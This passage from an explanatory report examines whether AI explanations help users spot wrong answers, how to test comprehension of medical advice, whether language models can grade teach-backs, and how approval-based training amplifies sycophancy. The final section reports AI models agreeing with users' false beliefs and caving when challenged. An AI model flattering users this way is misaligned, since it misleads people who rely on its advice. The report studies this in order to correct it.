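Among people with the bar chart, the full chatbot also raised scores on questions that the chart could answer, from 67.6% to 80.4%, so they had not simply learned to answer "cannot tell" to everything. But the chatbot had advantages that it might not have elsewhere. Its users spent about six minutes longer on the study than people who had only the chart. The researchers had also programmed it with common misreadings from the interviews, and the test asked about the same kinds of mistake. An assistant that has to explain a new subject to every user would not have a list like that.

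The participants' ratings barely reflected these gains. People who used the full chatbot did not rate the charts as significantly easier to understand than people who had only the chart did. People whose chatbot explained only the limits rated the bar chart as less detailed, even though the chart was the same and they understood it better. Telling people what an explanation leaves out can evidently improve their understanding while making the explanation look worse. Supplying another chart brought the rating back up.

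### Telling right answers from wrong ones

People can understand an explanation and still accept the wrong answer it defends, so they also need to be able to tell right answers from wrong ones. Researchers can measure this ability, called discrimination, by showing people a mix of right and wrong AI answers and recording which ones they accept.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, used hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges. They recruited people who had finished secondary school, expecting them to be able to follow an explanation but not to solve the problems. Each participant saw eight problems with answers from the AI model DeepSeek R1, four right and four wrong, and earned a 25-cent bonus each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

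The researchers randomly assigned people to five groups of 25, which saw different things alongside the answers:

- nothing else;
- the reasoning trace, which is the raw text that the model produced while working towards its answer;
- a short summary of that trace;
- a one-sided explanation, in which another model argued that the answer was right;
- a two-sided explanation, in which that model gave reasons why the answer might be right and reasons why it might be wrong.

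| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Correct judgements | False trust | Rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% | 47.3% | – |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% | 41.9% | 56.5% |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% | 43.6% | 64.0% |
| One-sided explanation | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% | 43.9% | 83.0% |
| Two-sided explanation | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% | 40.9% | 72.4% |

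Guessing would give 50% correct judgements, so nobody did very well. The paper's appendix gives slightly different figures, such as 53.1% correct with no explanation, but they support the same conclusion.

The abstract's conclusions don't fit the figures well. It calls reasoning traces and one-sided explanations "persuasive but not informative", because they make people accept more answers whether or not the answers are right, and says that only two-sided explanations help people tell right from wrong. But people who saw reasoning traces accepted many more right answers than people who saw nothing, and almost exactly the same share of wrong ones. They made as many correct judgements as people who saw two-sided explanations. Even people who saw summaries accepted slightly more right answers and slightly fewer wrong ones.

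One-sided explanations come closer to only making people more willing to accept answers. They raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four percentage points, but of right answers by about 14.

The paper also says that traces and one-sided explanations significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation, but its figures show that false trust was highest with no explanation. A footnote acknowledges this and suggests that people who saw only an answer had no way to tell whether it was right.

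Part of the confusion may come from the name. Palod and colleagues define false trust as the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If people accept a proportion r of right answers and w of wrong ones, and half of all the answers are wrong, then:

false trust = w/(w + r)

With no explanation, false trust is 54.2/(54.2 + 60.4), or 47.3%. With one-sided explanations, it is 58.0/(58.0 + 74.0), or 43.9%. People who saw one-sided explanations accepted more wrong answers, but their false trust was lower because their acceptance of right answers rose more. The acceptance rate for wrong answers therefore also matters to anyone worried about harm from bad advice.

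### How strong is the case for two-sided explanations?

Two-sided explanations did best on false trust and on wrong answers. People who saw them accepted 57.3% of answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation, but more of the answers they accepted were right. This suggests that the explanations didn't just make people more suspicious in general.

The statistical evidence is thin, though. The researchers tested each of the other groups against the two-sided group, using a model that allowed for differences between people and between problems:

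- People with no explanation made significantly fewer correct judgements (P = 0.032). The simple difference between the groups was 7.3 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval ran from −2.6 to 17.0, so it could be zero.
- People with reasoning traces made just as many correct judgements (P = 0.933).
- People with one-sided explanations had about 1.7 times the odds of accepting a wrong answer (P = 0.017).

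These were three of 12 such comparisons on correct judgements and on the acceptance of right and wrong answers. Neither of the significant results would remain significant after a strict correction for 12 comparisons. The paper's main claim depends on how traces and one-sided explanations compare with no explanation, but it doesn't report a test of this. With only 25 people in each group, such a test might well have been inconclusive.

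Two other studies, cited by Palod and colleagues, support the general worry about one-sided explanations. Bansal and colleagues found that explanations made people agree more with an AI whether or not it was right. Kim and colleagues found the same for language models, though people relied less on wrong answers when they saw sources or when the explanation contradicted itself.

It isn't obvious why two-sided explanations would help, since the reasons against an answer can be very weak. The case against one correct answer was that someone might have made a calculation mistake, such as getting −1 instead of 1 in one step. This tells the reader where a mistake could be, but gives no reason to think there is one. Perhaps the case against an answer was more convincing when the answer was wrong, or seeing any objection made people read the argument more carefully. Palod and colleagues did not test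 either possibility.

### Helpful explanations and correct judgements

Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. One-sided explanations did best, at 83.0%, and reasoning traces did worst, at 56.5%. This ranking is backwards, because the one-sided explanations could not show how the AI had reached its answer. The researchers got them by giving a different model the answer and telling it to defend that answer. The traces at least came from the model that produced the answer, although other research suggests that traces don't always reflect what a model is doing.

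Feeling helped was not a reliable sign of good judgement either. People accepted 86.7% of answers when they called the reasoning trace helpful and 35.6% when they called it unhelpful, but they judged 55.8% of answers correctly in the first case and 66.7% in the second. This doesn't prove that feeling helped made people worse at judging, because some may have called a trace helpful after deciding that the answer was right. But a developer who kept the traces that people found helpful would be keeping the ones that went with worse judgements. The pattern reversed for the other model's explanations. People judged 64.0% of answers correctly when they found a two-sided explanation helpful and 50.9% when they didn't. For one-sided explanations, the figures were 59.6% and 50.0%.

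What people already knew also mattered. Those who said they knew the answer to a problem did best with no explanation (80.0% correct judgements) and worst with two-sided explanations (61.5%). Those who said they couldn't solve it scored 46.7% with no explanation and 56.7% with two-sided ones. Splitting such small groups makes these figures unreliable, but invented objections could plausibly confuse people who would otherwise have been right.

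Explanations probably help most when they give people something to check. The inspectors who found more defects with the help of AI charts could look at the part of the circuit board that the chart highlighted. Someone who can't do the maths can't check a page of algebra in the same way, and has to go by how convincing it sounds. Most people who ask an assistant about warfarin can't check the answer either, unless it refers them to a source such as the leaflet in the box or a pharmacist.

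Two-sided explanations could also do more harm than good if an assistant is usually right. Half of the answers in the experiment were wrong, which is far more than would be acceptable from a medical assistant. Suppose 950 of an assistant's 1,000 answers are right, and people accept right answers and wrong answers as often as they did in the experiment. Switching from one-sided to two-sided explanations would then stop people from accepting five or six wrong answers but make them reject about 60 more right ones.

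In practice, people would probably learn to trust such an assistant and accept more of its answers, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Whether the switch is worthwhile would still depend on how much harm people suffer when they reject good advice. Someone who ignores a correct suggestion about how to rest an ankle may limp for a few more days, but someone who ignores the warning about ibuprofen after reading a list of reasons it might be wrong could have a serious bleed.

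## How would one test whether a user has understood AI advice?

Much of what a test for AI advice needs already exists in other fields. Researchers who study informed consent have worked out how to write and score comprehension questions, and drug regulators have rules for deciding whether ordinary people can follow a medicine leaflet without help. But regulators check a leaflet's content before the public relies on it. Because an AI's advice may be wrong, a test also has to show whether users notice errors.

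### Deciding what the user needs to understand

Suppose the person with the sprained ankle gets this reply: "Don't take ibuprofen while you're on warfarin, because together they can cause serious bleeding, including in your stomach, where you might not notice it. Take paracetamol instead, and no more than four 500 mg tablets a day if you need it for longer than a few days. Get medical help if your stools turn black and tarry."

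Testing every detail would be tedious, and some details matter more than others. The FDA's *Label Comprehension Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2010), the US regulator's guidance for companies that sell medicines over the counter, recommends listing the important messages before the study starts. The main one should be the message with the greatest clinical consequence. Here, the main message is to avoid ibuprofen and similar painkillers, followed by the paracetamol limit and the warning sign. A developer that chose the messages after seeing the results could leave out the ones people had failed to understand.

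The European Commission's *Guidance concerning consultations with target patient groups for the package leaflet* (2006) calls for evidence that people can find the relevant information, interpret it and describe what they would do with it. At least some of the questions should therefore require users to decide what to take, not just show that they know the messages.

### Why the answer key can't come from the reply

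The easiest way to decide which answers are correct is to take them from the assistant's reply. This reply-based key works as long as the reply is right. Suppose, though, that the assistant had told the user, "Ibuprofen is fine with warfarin for a few days, as long as you take it with food to protect your stomach." This is wrong and dangerous, not least because food doesn't stop ibuprofen from interfering with clotting. The two kinds of key would then give opposite marks:

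| User's answer after the wrong advice | Reply-based key | Independent key |
|---|---|---|
| "I can take ibuprofen if I eat first." | Correct | Wrong |
| "It told me to take ibuprofen, but I don't think that's safe with warfarin. I'll ask the pharmacist." | Wrong | Correct |

If an AI's advice contains a dangerous mistake, a user can understand the advice perfectly and be in danger because of it. A test with an answer key based on the AI's reply would pass that user and fail one who caught the mistake.

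A pharmacist could write the answer key from official guidance, such as the NHS's advice on warfarin, without seeing the assistant's reply. A second pharmacist could then answer the same questions. If they disagreed on a question, the developer would need to reword it, drop it or accept both answers.

The answers are still worth marking against the reply too, because a developer with only the independent score couldn't tell whether to fix the facts or the wording. If users do well on the reply-based key and badly on the independent one, the explanation was clear but the advice was wrong. If they do badly on both, they may not have followed the explanation.

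Developers could have a language model write the questions from each reply, which would automatically produce an answer key based on that reply. The questions would need checking even when the source text is sound. *Artificial intelligence for clinical trial design, conduct, and analysis* describes a study in which GPT-4 wrote multiple-choice questions from the consent forms for cancer trials. These matched human annotations more than 85% of the time, and errors occurred when the model went beyond the form. If the rate were exactly 85% and errors were independent, more than half of five-question tests would contain at least one faulty question.

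### Five questions and a teach-back

Each of the following questions tests a different part of understanding. The answers come from the independent key.

| What it tests | Question | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Which common painkiller is usually safe with warfarin, and how much can you take if you need it for more than a few days? | Paracetamol, up to four 500 mg tablets a day |
| Inference | Someone on warfarin has taken ibuprofen for two days and has seen no blood. Does this mean they aren't bleeding? Why? | No, because they could be bleeding inside, for example in the stomach |
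| A changed case | You have no ibuprofen, but you find some naproxen. Is it okay to take it tonight? Why? | No, unless a doctor has approved it, because it carries the same kind of risk |
| Appreciation | How does the risk of bleeding apply to you? | It applies because I take warfarin, even if I've never had a bleed |
| Uncertainty | You also take a herbal sleeping tablet. Can you tell from the reply whether it is safe with warfarin? | No, the reply doesn't cover it, so I'd need to check |

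Asking users to explain their answers matters because someone who knows nothing has a 50% chance of correctly guessing whether naproxen is okay to take. The FDA recommends following such yes-or-no questions with "Why did you say that?" It also advises companies to use multiple-choice questions sparingly and to include "I don't know" as an option.

A second changed case should have the opposite answer. For example, the tester could ask whether the warning about warfarin applies to the user's partner, who has also sprained an ankle but takes no medicines. It doesn't, though the partner may have other reasons to avoid ibuprofen. Someone who has only learned that ibuprofen is bad would get the naproxen question right and this one wrong.

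The uncertainty question is the easiest to get right by accident. The FDA warns against offering "talk to a doctor" as a multiple-choice option, because people who don't know the answer choose it because it seems responsible. Even without options, a cautious user might answer "I'd check with the pharmacist" to every question. The test therefore also needs similar questions that the reply does answer, and the two kinds should be scored separately.

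Xuan and colleagues' study of the chatbot that explained the limits of AI charts shows why the separate scores matter. Each participant answered ten questions, and the correct answer to six of them was "cannot tell from this explanation", so giving that answer every time would have scored 60%. People who had only a chart averaged less than that, at 49% or 40% depending on the chart. People who had used the full chatbot averaged 76% and 72%.

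The teach-back prompt should come before the five questions, because the questions give away some of the content. It could read, "We want to check whether the explanation was clear. A friend who also takes warfarin has sprained an ankle. What would you tell them to do, and why?" The European Commission's 2009 guideline on medicine leaflets, which *KMAG 19 Readability* (2025) reproduces, similarly advises interviewers to reassure people that the test is of the document and not of them, and to ask for answers in their own words. It also advises wording the questions differently from the leaflet, so that people can't answer by matching phrases.

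The grader can use the rubric from the earlier ankle example, which gives up to two points each for what to avoid, why, and what to take. The longer reply calls for one more row:

| Topic | 0 points | 1 point | 2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| When to get help | No mention | "See someone if you're worried" | Get medical help for black, tarry stools |

The grader should also fail any answer that recommends an unsafe drug, whatever its total score. Suppose a user says, "No ibuprofen or naproxen, they can make your stomach bleed. Have paracetamol, up to four a day. If it's really bad, one ibuprofen with dinner won't hurt." This earns 6 points out of 8, but a friend who followed it could end up in hospital.

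### Setting up the experiment

These questions can show whether one person understood one reply. To find out whether explanations help people in general, a developer would need an experiment with several pieces of advice, some of them deliberately wrong:

1. Participants take a pre-test on other combinations of medicines.
2. A computer randomly assigns half of them to see advice alone, such as "Take paracetamol, not ibuprofen", and half to see the advice with an explanation.
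3. Everyone reads ten replies about different imagined patients, five right and five wrong, and decides whether to follow each one.
4. Everyone does the teach-back and the questions for some of the replies, which stay on the screen.
5. The researchers reveal which advice was wrong, explain why, and check that everyone now knows the right answer.
6. Two weeks later, everyone takes another test without seeing the replies.

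The pre-test measures how much people already knew. Without it, a participant who had worked in a pharmacy would seem to have learned a great deal from the explanation. The pre-test uses different combinations of medicines from the main test so that it doesn't reveal its questions.

The test needs a group that sees only the advice, because people might do just as well without an explanation. Comparing two explanations could show which was better, but both might be useless or harmful.

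The wrong advice creates an ethical problem because some participants will close the window before they see a correction, even one planned for ten minutes later. Nobody who takes warfarin should therefore read a convincing argument for taking ibuprofen with it. The wrong replies should go only to people who don't take the medicines in question or look after anyone who does. But these people can only imagine that the advice applies to them, so they can't give a real answer to the appreciation question. A separate group who do take warfarin could answer it after reading only correct advice.

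Debriefing also changes what the retest measures. The second score shows how much people remember of the right advice and whether the correction of the wrong advice lasted. Researchers could learn how long people go on believing a mistake by leaving it uncorrected for two weeks, but that would be hard to justify.

Researchers should also keep the decision to follow the advice separate from the comprehension score. The FDA excludes from its comprehension studies any questions about what people intend to do, and warns that the results don't predict how people will use a medicine.

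### When people accept more advice but judge it no better

Suppose the experiment gives these invented results:

| Group | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 70% | 50% |
| Advice with explanation | 85% | 70% |

A developer who looked only at the first column would conclude that explanations work. But they made people more willing to follow bad advice too. To find out whether people got better at telling the two apart, researchers can use a measure called d′ ("d prime"):

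d′ = z(acceptance of right advice) − z(acceptance of wrong advice)

The idea is that users accept advice if it seems plausible enough. Right advice seems more plausible on average, though some wrong advice seems just as plausible. If the plausibility of each kind follows a bell curve with the same spread, d′ is the distance between the two averages, in standard deviations. The function z converts a percentage into a position on the curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes 0.524 and 85% becomes 1.036. A d′ of zero means people can't tell right advice from wrong.

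With advice alone, d′ is 0.524 − 0, or 0.52. With explanations, it is 1.036 − 0.524, or 0.51. People accepted more advice with explanations but were no better at telling right advice from wrong. The average of the two z values, which measures how willing people are to accept advice of either kind, rose from 0.26 to 0.78. If acceptance of wrong advice had instead fallen to 40% while acceptance of right advice rose to 85%, d′ would have reached 1.29, and the explanations would have made people much better at telling the two apart.

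Measuring only the percentage of correct decisions can hide this. If an assistant were right 95% of the time and people behaved as they did in the invented experiment, explanations would raise the share of correct decisions from 69% to about 82%. This benefit would come entirely from people accepting more of a reliable assistant's advice. They would be no better at spotting its mistakes, and would follow 70% of its wrong advice instead of 50%.

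The d′ values are also uncertain. Suppose each group had 40 people and each person judged five right and five wrong replies, giving 200 judgements of each kind of reply per group. If the judgements were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the change in d′ would run from about −0.39 to +0.36. The experiment would be too small to tell whether the explanations had moderately helped or harmed people's judgement. With ten times as many judgements, the interval would shrink to about 0.12 either side of the estimate.

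Real explanations don't always follow this pattern. In the experiment by Palod and colleagues, d′ works out to about 0.16 for people who saw only the answers and 0.44 for people who saw one-sided explanations, although both groups were small.

### Predicting what the assistant will say

Researchers need a separate test to find out whether people understand how the assistant behaves. They can ask people to predict its answers to new cases, as in the experiment with the wavy lines. Researchers call this ability simulatability.

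In the ankle example, researchers might ask the user, "Would the assistant have advised against ibuprofen if you hadn't mentioned warfarin?" Another question could replace "warfarin" with a brand name or "the tablets for my heart". The correct answer is whatever the assistant says, so researchers have to put each changed question to it, preferably several times in case its answer varies. Users can also show understanding by correctly predicting bad advice. A user who foresees that the assistant will miss the danger if they write "heart tablets" understands an important limitation of the assistant.

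*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested whether a language model's explanations of its own answers help people predict its answers to follow-up questions. The 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer, and a follow-up question. They predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In the second phase, they also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer.

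Average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38, but accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. That is about 15 more correct predictions out of 700, which could easily be due to chance. Everyone first made predictions without explanations, so practice may have contributed to either rise. Accuracy did not improve for two of the seven kinds of follow-up question, although the paper's abstract describes a consistent improvement.

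The kind of follow-up mattered much more than the explanation. When the follow-up changed only a word, such as "all" to "some", people got 82% right without an explanation, since they could usually assume the answer would stay the same. When it reversed an assumption behind the first question, they got 36% right without an explanation and 40% with one, both worse than chance. A test of small changes would therefore make users look as if they understood the system when they were only repeating its last answer. Asking what happens without the warfarin is more informative because the assistant's answer may well change.

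Explanations sometimes misled people. Hong and Roth give an example of how a persuasive detail can lead someone to replace a correct prediction with a wrong one. One participant noticed that an explanation compared postal workers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that the model would call police work dangerous.

The researchers also had language models make the predictions. Explanations raised average accuracy by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and about 15 for a stronger one, compared with two for people. These figures aren't fully comparable, because the models could also answer that there wasn't enough information to make a prediction. On the questions that people answered, the model's predictions matched theirs only about 60% of the time, even though there were only two possible answers. A developer who tested explanations on simulated users could therefore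 greatly overestimate how much they help real ones.

An earlier experiment by Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues (2024), described in *Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-Based xAI Systems*, was more encouraging. They taught people about an AI that predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. One group read a report containing all the explanations. The other got the same explanations from a chatbot by choosing from a list of questions, such as what would happen if the person's investment income changed.

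Participants first classified ten people using their own intuition, and the two groups did about equally well (P = 0.39). They then studied other examples along with the AI's predictions. Finally, they predicted how the AI would classify the original ten people. The chatbot group did significantly better (P = 0.004), but its members didn't feel they understood the AI better and weren't more confident in their predictions.

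This is good evidence that letting people choose their questions can help, but the researchers analysed only 107 of the 200 people they recruited. They excluded, among others, people who justified their predictions with "work-life balance", a random detail that the AI did not use. This removed careless participants, but probably also some who had tried and misunderstood, so the result applies best to people who pay attention.

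Participants were poor judges of which questions helped them. Those who understood the AI best had often asked what would happen if a single detail changed. Yet both they and those who understood it least rated the answers to this question least useful.

### What counts as a pass?

Medicine regulators set pass marks for comprehension tests to judge the leaflet or label rather than the reader. If too many people get an answer wrong, the company has to improve the text. A developer can likewise improve an AI reply if too many users misunderstand it.

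The example test in *KMAG 19 Readability* uses 12 to 15 questions and at least 20 participants. At least 90% of participants should be able to find each piece of information, and 90% of those should be able to show that they understand it. Since 90% of 90% is 81%, 16 out of 20 people have to find the information and answer correctly. The 16 can be different people for each question, but every question has to reach that mark, and the company cannot average the results. The guideline also forbids adding easy questions just to pass.

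The Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Readability testing and bridging* applies the same standard and adds that interviewers often count information as not found if someone takes more than two minutes to find it. *Instructions on the readability and simplicity testing of the package leaflet* (2026), from the Croatian medicines agency HALMED, still refers companies to the 2009 guideline.

Not averaging the scores makes sense because a high average could hide the fact that nobody knew to avoid naproxen. The MacArthur capacity interview has no total score for the same reason.

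Twenty people are too few to measure understanding precisely. If only 70% of the public understood an answer, 16 or more out of 20 would still get it right about 24% of the time. If 90% of the public understood each of 15 answers, a leaflet would fall short of 16 out of 20 on at least one answer about half the time, assuming the results were independent. The European method is better suited to finding problems in a leaflet than to measuring understanding, since companies test ten people, revise the text and test again.

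The FDA sets no fixed pass mark. Before the study, the company chooses a target for each main message based on how much harm a misunderstanding could do. The label meets a target only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for correct answers is above it. Suppose the target for the message about avoiding ibuprofen is 85%, and 90% of participants get it right. With 100 participants, the interval starts at about 83%, so the label fails. With 400, it starts at about 87%, so the label passes. With 20 participants, 16 correct answers would give an interval that starts below 60%.

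The FDA's method is better for testing a reply that could seriously hurt someone, and the European method is better for improving drafts cheaply. The FDA also asks for separate results for people with low literacy. Without them, a test could show that 90% of users understood a reply and miss that half of those with low literacy misunderstood it.

Neither method fully suits AI, because a leaflet stays the same after it passes its test, while an assistant may word its advice differently for every user. The European practice of "bridging" offers a partial solution. Regulators let a company rely on the test of an earlier leaflet if the new one is similar enough in content and layout. Norway's agency also describes "focus tests", which may use only a couple of questions about new safety information. A developer could similarly test a sample of replies about blood thinners and painkillers, then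 run a short test when a new model words them differently. The developer would have to show that the untested replies were similar enough to the tested ones, which is harder when nobody has read most of them.

### Can an AI run and grade the teach-back?

A pharmacist can't grade a teach-back after every conversation with an AI assistant, so a developer would probably use a language model. Four studies compared models' grades with people's. They covered very different material:

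- *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026) checked a model's grades for 400 short answers, some of them to maths problems. Language models had written the answers, including the model that graded them.
- *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* (2026) covered 1,200 answers by students.
- Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *DischargeBench*, used simulated patients' answers about what to do after leaving hospital.
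- *AI-simulated clinical consultations* used a model and three clinicians to mark a chatbot playing a doctor.

| Study | Agreement between model and people (κ) | Agreement between people (κ) |
|---|---|---|
| *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* | 0.93 and 0.97 | 0.95 |
| *Automated grading of Linux/bash examinations using large language models* | 0.886 for the best model | 0.948 |
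| Jang and colleagues | 0.622 | 0.815 |
| *AI-simulated clinical consultations* | 0.39 on average | 0.33 on average |

The figures aren't strictly comparable, because the middle two are weighted so that a near miss counts as less of a disagreement. But models seem to agree with people almost perfectly when an answer is short and clearly right or wrong, and less well when people explain things in their own words. In the last study, the model agreed with the clinicians slightly better than they agreed with each other, but this is a low standard. It also struggled where an answer called for stricter marking, which is worrying for answers about medicines such as ibuprofen.

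The study by Jang and colleagues is the closest match to teach-back. In their simulation, a language model explained a discharge plan to a patient played by another model. The patient then answered six open questions, which a third model marked as correct, partly correct or wrong. The grader took its answers from the hospital's discharge note, not from the explanation, so a patient who had learned a mistake from the explanation would lose marks.

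Patients who talked to GPT-5.5, the best model at explaining, earned 72% of the available marks. Yet the grader had given its conversations almost full marks for clarity, responsiveness and clinical relevance. If users' ratings were similarly high, a developer who relied on them would see little to improve.

GPT-5.5's patients averaged 80% when they had a neutral personality and 53% when they were distrustful, mostly because the distrustful ones couldn't restate their diagnosis. Some of them may have understood the diagnosis but refused to accept it. If a patient answers, "They say it's my heart, but I don't believe them," the grader should give credit for comprehension and record the disbelief separately, as in a capacity interview.

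Simulated patients probably make explanations look better than they are. Those in the study could draw on the whole conversation when answering, whereas a real patient would have forgotten some of it. *Enhancing Patient-Centric Communication* (2025) also found that a language model tended to underestimate how difficult people would find long discharge summaries. Jang and colleagues present their test as a way to screen models before trials with people, and say they have not yet checked it against real encounters.

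*Enhancing Patients' Informed Consent Through AI* describes a randomised trial by Aydin and colleagues with real patients, some of whom could ask GPT-3 about a coronary angiogram, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. These patients understood the risks significantly better than those who had the usual conversation with a doctor (P < 0.001), though the two groups were about equally satisfied (P = 0.58). GPT-3 answered questions instead of asking them, so the trial doesn't show whether an AI can run a teach-back well.

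A developer can make automatic grading more reliable by writing a rubric for the particular task. *SoK* (2026), a review of methods for grading legal answers, concludes that such a rubric does more than anything else to bring automatic grades into line with human ones. In the ankle example, the rubric should state that naproxen counts as a similar painkiller, rather than leave the grader to decide whether an answer is "accurate and complete".

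The instructions around the rubric need testing too. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* (2026) reports on 570 students' answers to a computer vision exam that two people had also graded. The best model's marks were off by an average of 1.64 points out of 35, while the two people differed by 2.61. But when the researchers told models to be strict graders, 14 of the 17 models with downloadable weights went badly wrong, and three stopped grading. Two sentences about withholding credit, including "never give partial credit", caused most of the damage. A developer trying to be careful about warfarin might well write a similar instruction.

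The assistant also should not mark answers without an answer key. If it has wrongly learned that ibuprofen is safe with warfarin, it may give that advice and then mark a user correct for repeating it. The study of short answers found no sign that a model favoured its own answers, but its grader had a reference answer to check against. The teach-back grader should likewise have the pharmacist's key, and people should regrade a sample of the answers, including some it passed as safe.

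If users speak their answers, grading also depends on the transcript. *AI-Augmented Teach-Back in Dentistry* cites speech recognition error rates of 10–15% of words in structured clinical conversations. Most of these errors may be harmless, but if a system transcribes "I can't take ibuprofen" as "I can take ibuprofen", a user who understood the advice would fail, and the opposite error would pass a user who hadn't. Showing users the transcript before grading it would let them correct such mistakes.

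## Why does training on approval favour agreement?

A graded teach-back takes a user minutes, while a thumbs-up takes a second, so approval is the easier signal to train on. But people sometimes approve of a reply because it agrees with them. Training on approval can therefore make an assistant more sycophantic, although researchers disagree about how much sycophancy comes from this training.

### How approval training works

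Suppose the person with the sprained ankle writes, "I'm on warfarin, but ibuprofen is fine if I take it with food, isn't it?" One possible reply says yes and praises the user for thinking of their stomach. Another says no and explains the risk of bleeding. Developers use people's choices between such replies in four steps:

1. They train a language model on a vast amount of text, and then on examples of good replies. This last part is called supervised fine-tuning.
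2. The model writes two replies to the same message, and a rater picks the better one.
3. The developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the raters' choices by giving every reply a score.
4. They adjust the language model so that it writes high-scoring replies more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from how it wrote before.

In step 3, developers usually assume that the chance of a rater preferring reply 1 to reply 2 depends only on the difference between their scores, r₁ and r₂:

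P(reply 1 preferred) = 1/(1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

When two replies have equal scores, the formula gives each a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the chance to 73%. So if 73% of raters choose the reply that approves the ibuprofen, the reward model learns to score it about one point above the correction, whether or not the ibuprofen is safe.

A developer can also leave the language model unchanged, have it write several replies to each prompt, and keep only the one the reward model scores highest. Researchers use this method, called best-of-N sampling, to find out what a reward model favours.

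### Raters prefer the truth, but not reliably

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) presented early evidence that raters' choices encourage sycophancy. They tested five assistants trained on human feedback. When a user responded to an answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

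To find out what raters had rewarded, the researchers had GPT-4 label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's training data on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. Other things being equal, raters were more likely to choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs, biases and preferences. Such a match was consistently one of the best predictors of their choices. But raters were also more likely to choose a truthful reply, and no single feature changed a reply's chances by more than about six percentage points.

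The researchers then wrote messages in which a user stated one of 266 misconceptions. They compared corrections with replies that convincingly agreed with the user. The reward model for Claude 2 scored the agreeing reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the agreeing reply, but for the hardest misconceptions it scored lower 45% of the time. Human raters also usually preferred the explained correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. These raters didn't hold the misconceptions themselves, and they couldn't look anything up.

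This was a severe test, because each agreeing reply was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Ordinary flattery would be less convincing. But training also selects for high-scoring replies, so a developer can't assume that a model will never produce flattery this convincing.

A reward model that favoured some sycophantic replies did not always make the model more sycophantic overall. When the researchers used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies agreed less often with a wrong answer suggested by the user. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, however, the model became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to slant its feedback towards what they liked.

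### When training increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out the condition that separates these cases. It depends on the covariance between agreement and reward, which measures whether the two tend to rise together. Before approval training, the model might write a range of replies to a user with a false belief. If the replies that agree with the user tend to get higher reward scores, the covariance is positive.

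Let A be 1 if a reply agrees with the false belief and 0 if it corrects it. Let r be the reply's score, and let β be how hard the training pushes towards high scores. Ideal training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by e^(βr), then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The share of replies that agree after training is therefore

E[A·e^(βr)] / E[e^(βr)]

where E means the average over the starting model's replies. The covariance of two quantities is the average of their product minus the product of their averages. Subtracting the original share, E[A], therefore gives

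change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)]

When training pushes only gently, e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, and the result simplifies to

change in agreement ≈ β·Cov(A, r)

If a proportion p of the starting replies agree, this equals βp(1 − p) times the gap between the average scores of agreeing and correcting replies. So gentle training increases sycophancy when agreeing replies score higher on average.

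Suppose 20% of the model's replies say that ibuprofen is fine and score 1, while the rest are corrections and score 0. With β at 0.5, the approximation gives a rise of 8 percentage points, to 28%, and the exact formula gives 29%. With β at 3, the exact formula gives 83% agreement, although the raters' preferences haven't changed.

Harder training can increase agreement even when lighter training reduces it. Suppose the corrections all score 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth, an especially charming one, scores 5. Agreeing replies then average only 0.5. Training with β at 0.1 reduces agreement from 20% to 19%, but with β at 1 the few charming replies become much more common and agreement rises to 59%.

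Shapira and colleagues trace the higher scores for agreement to the raters. They suggest that raters may choose an agreeing reply because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. If shared mistakes matter, bias should be worst when people rate replies to their own messages, as users do when they click thumbs-up in a chat. This is a conjecture that the researchers did not test.

The researchers tested how often public reward models score agreement with a mistaken user above correction. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and compared the average scores. Agreement scored higher on about 30–40% of questions. Best-of-N sampling made the model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the rest, as the theory predicts. The theory assumes unlimited data and perfect training, so it predicts the direction of the change more reliably than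 its size.

### Subtracting points for agreement

The same mathematics suggests a fix. Whenever the user's belief is false, the developer subtracts a penalty, λ, from the score of any reply that agrees with it:

corrected score = r − λA

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start:

λ = (1/β)·ln(average e^(βr) for agreeing replies / average e^(βr) for correcting replies)

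If the calculated penalty is negative, no penalty is needed. In the simple ibuprofen example it is 1, which cancels the advantage of agreeing. The model still approves the ibuprofen 20% of the time, because the penalty only prevents that rate from increasing. A larger penalty could reduce the rate, but would change more of what the model had learned from raters.

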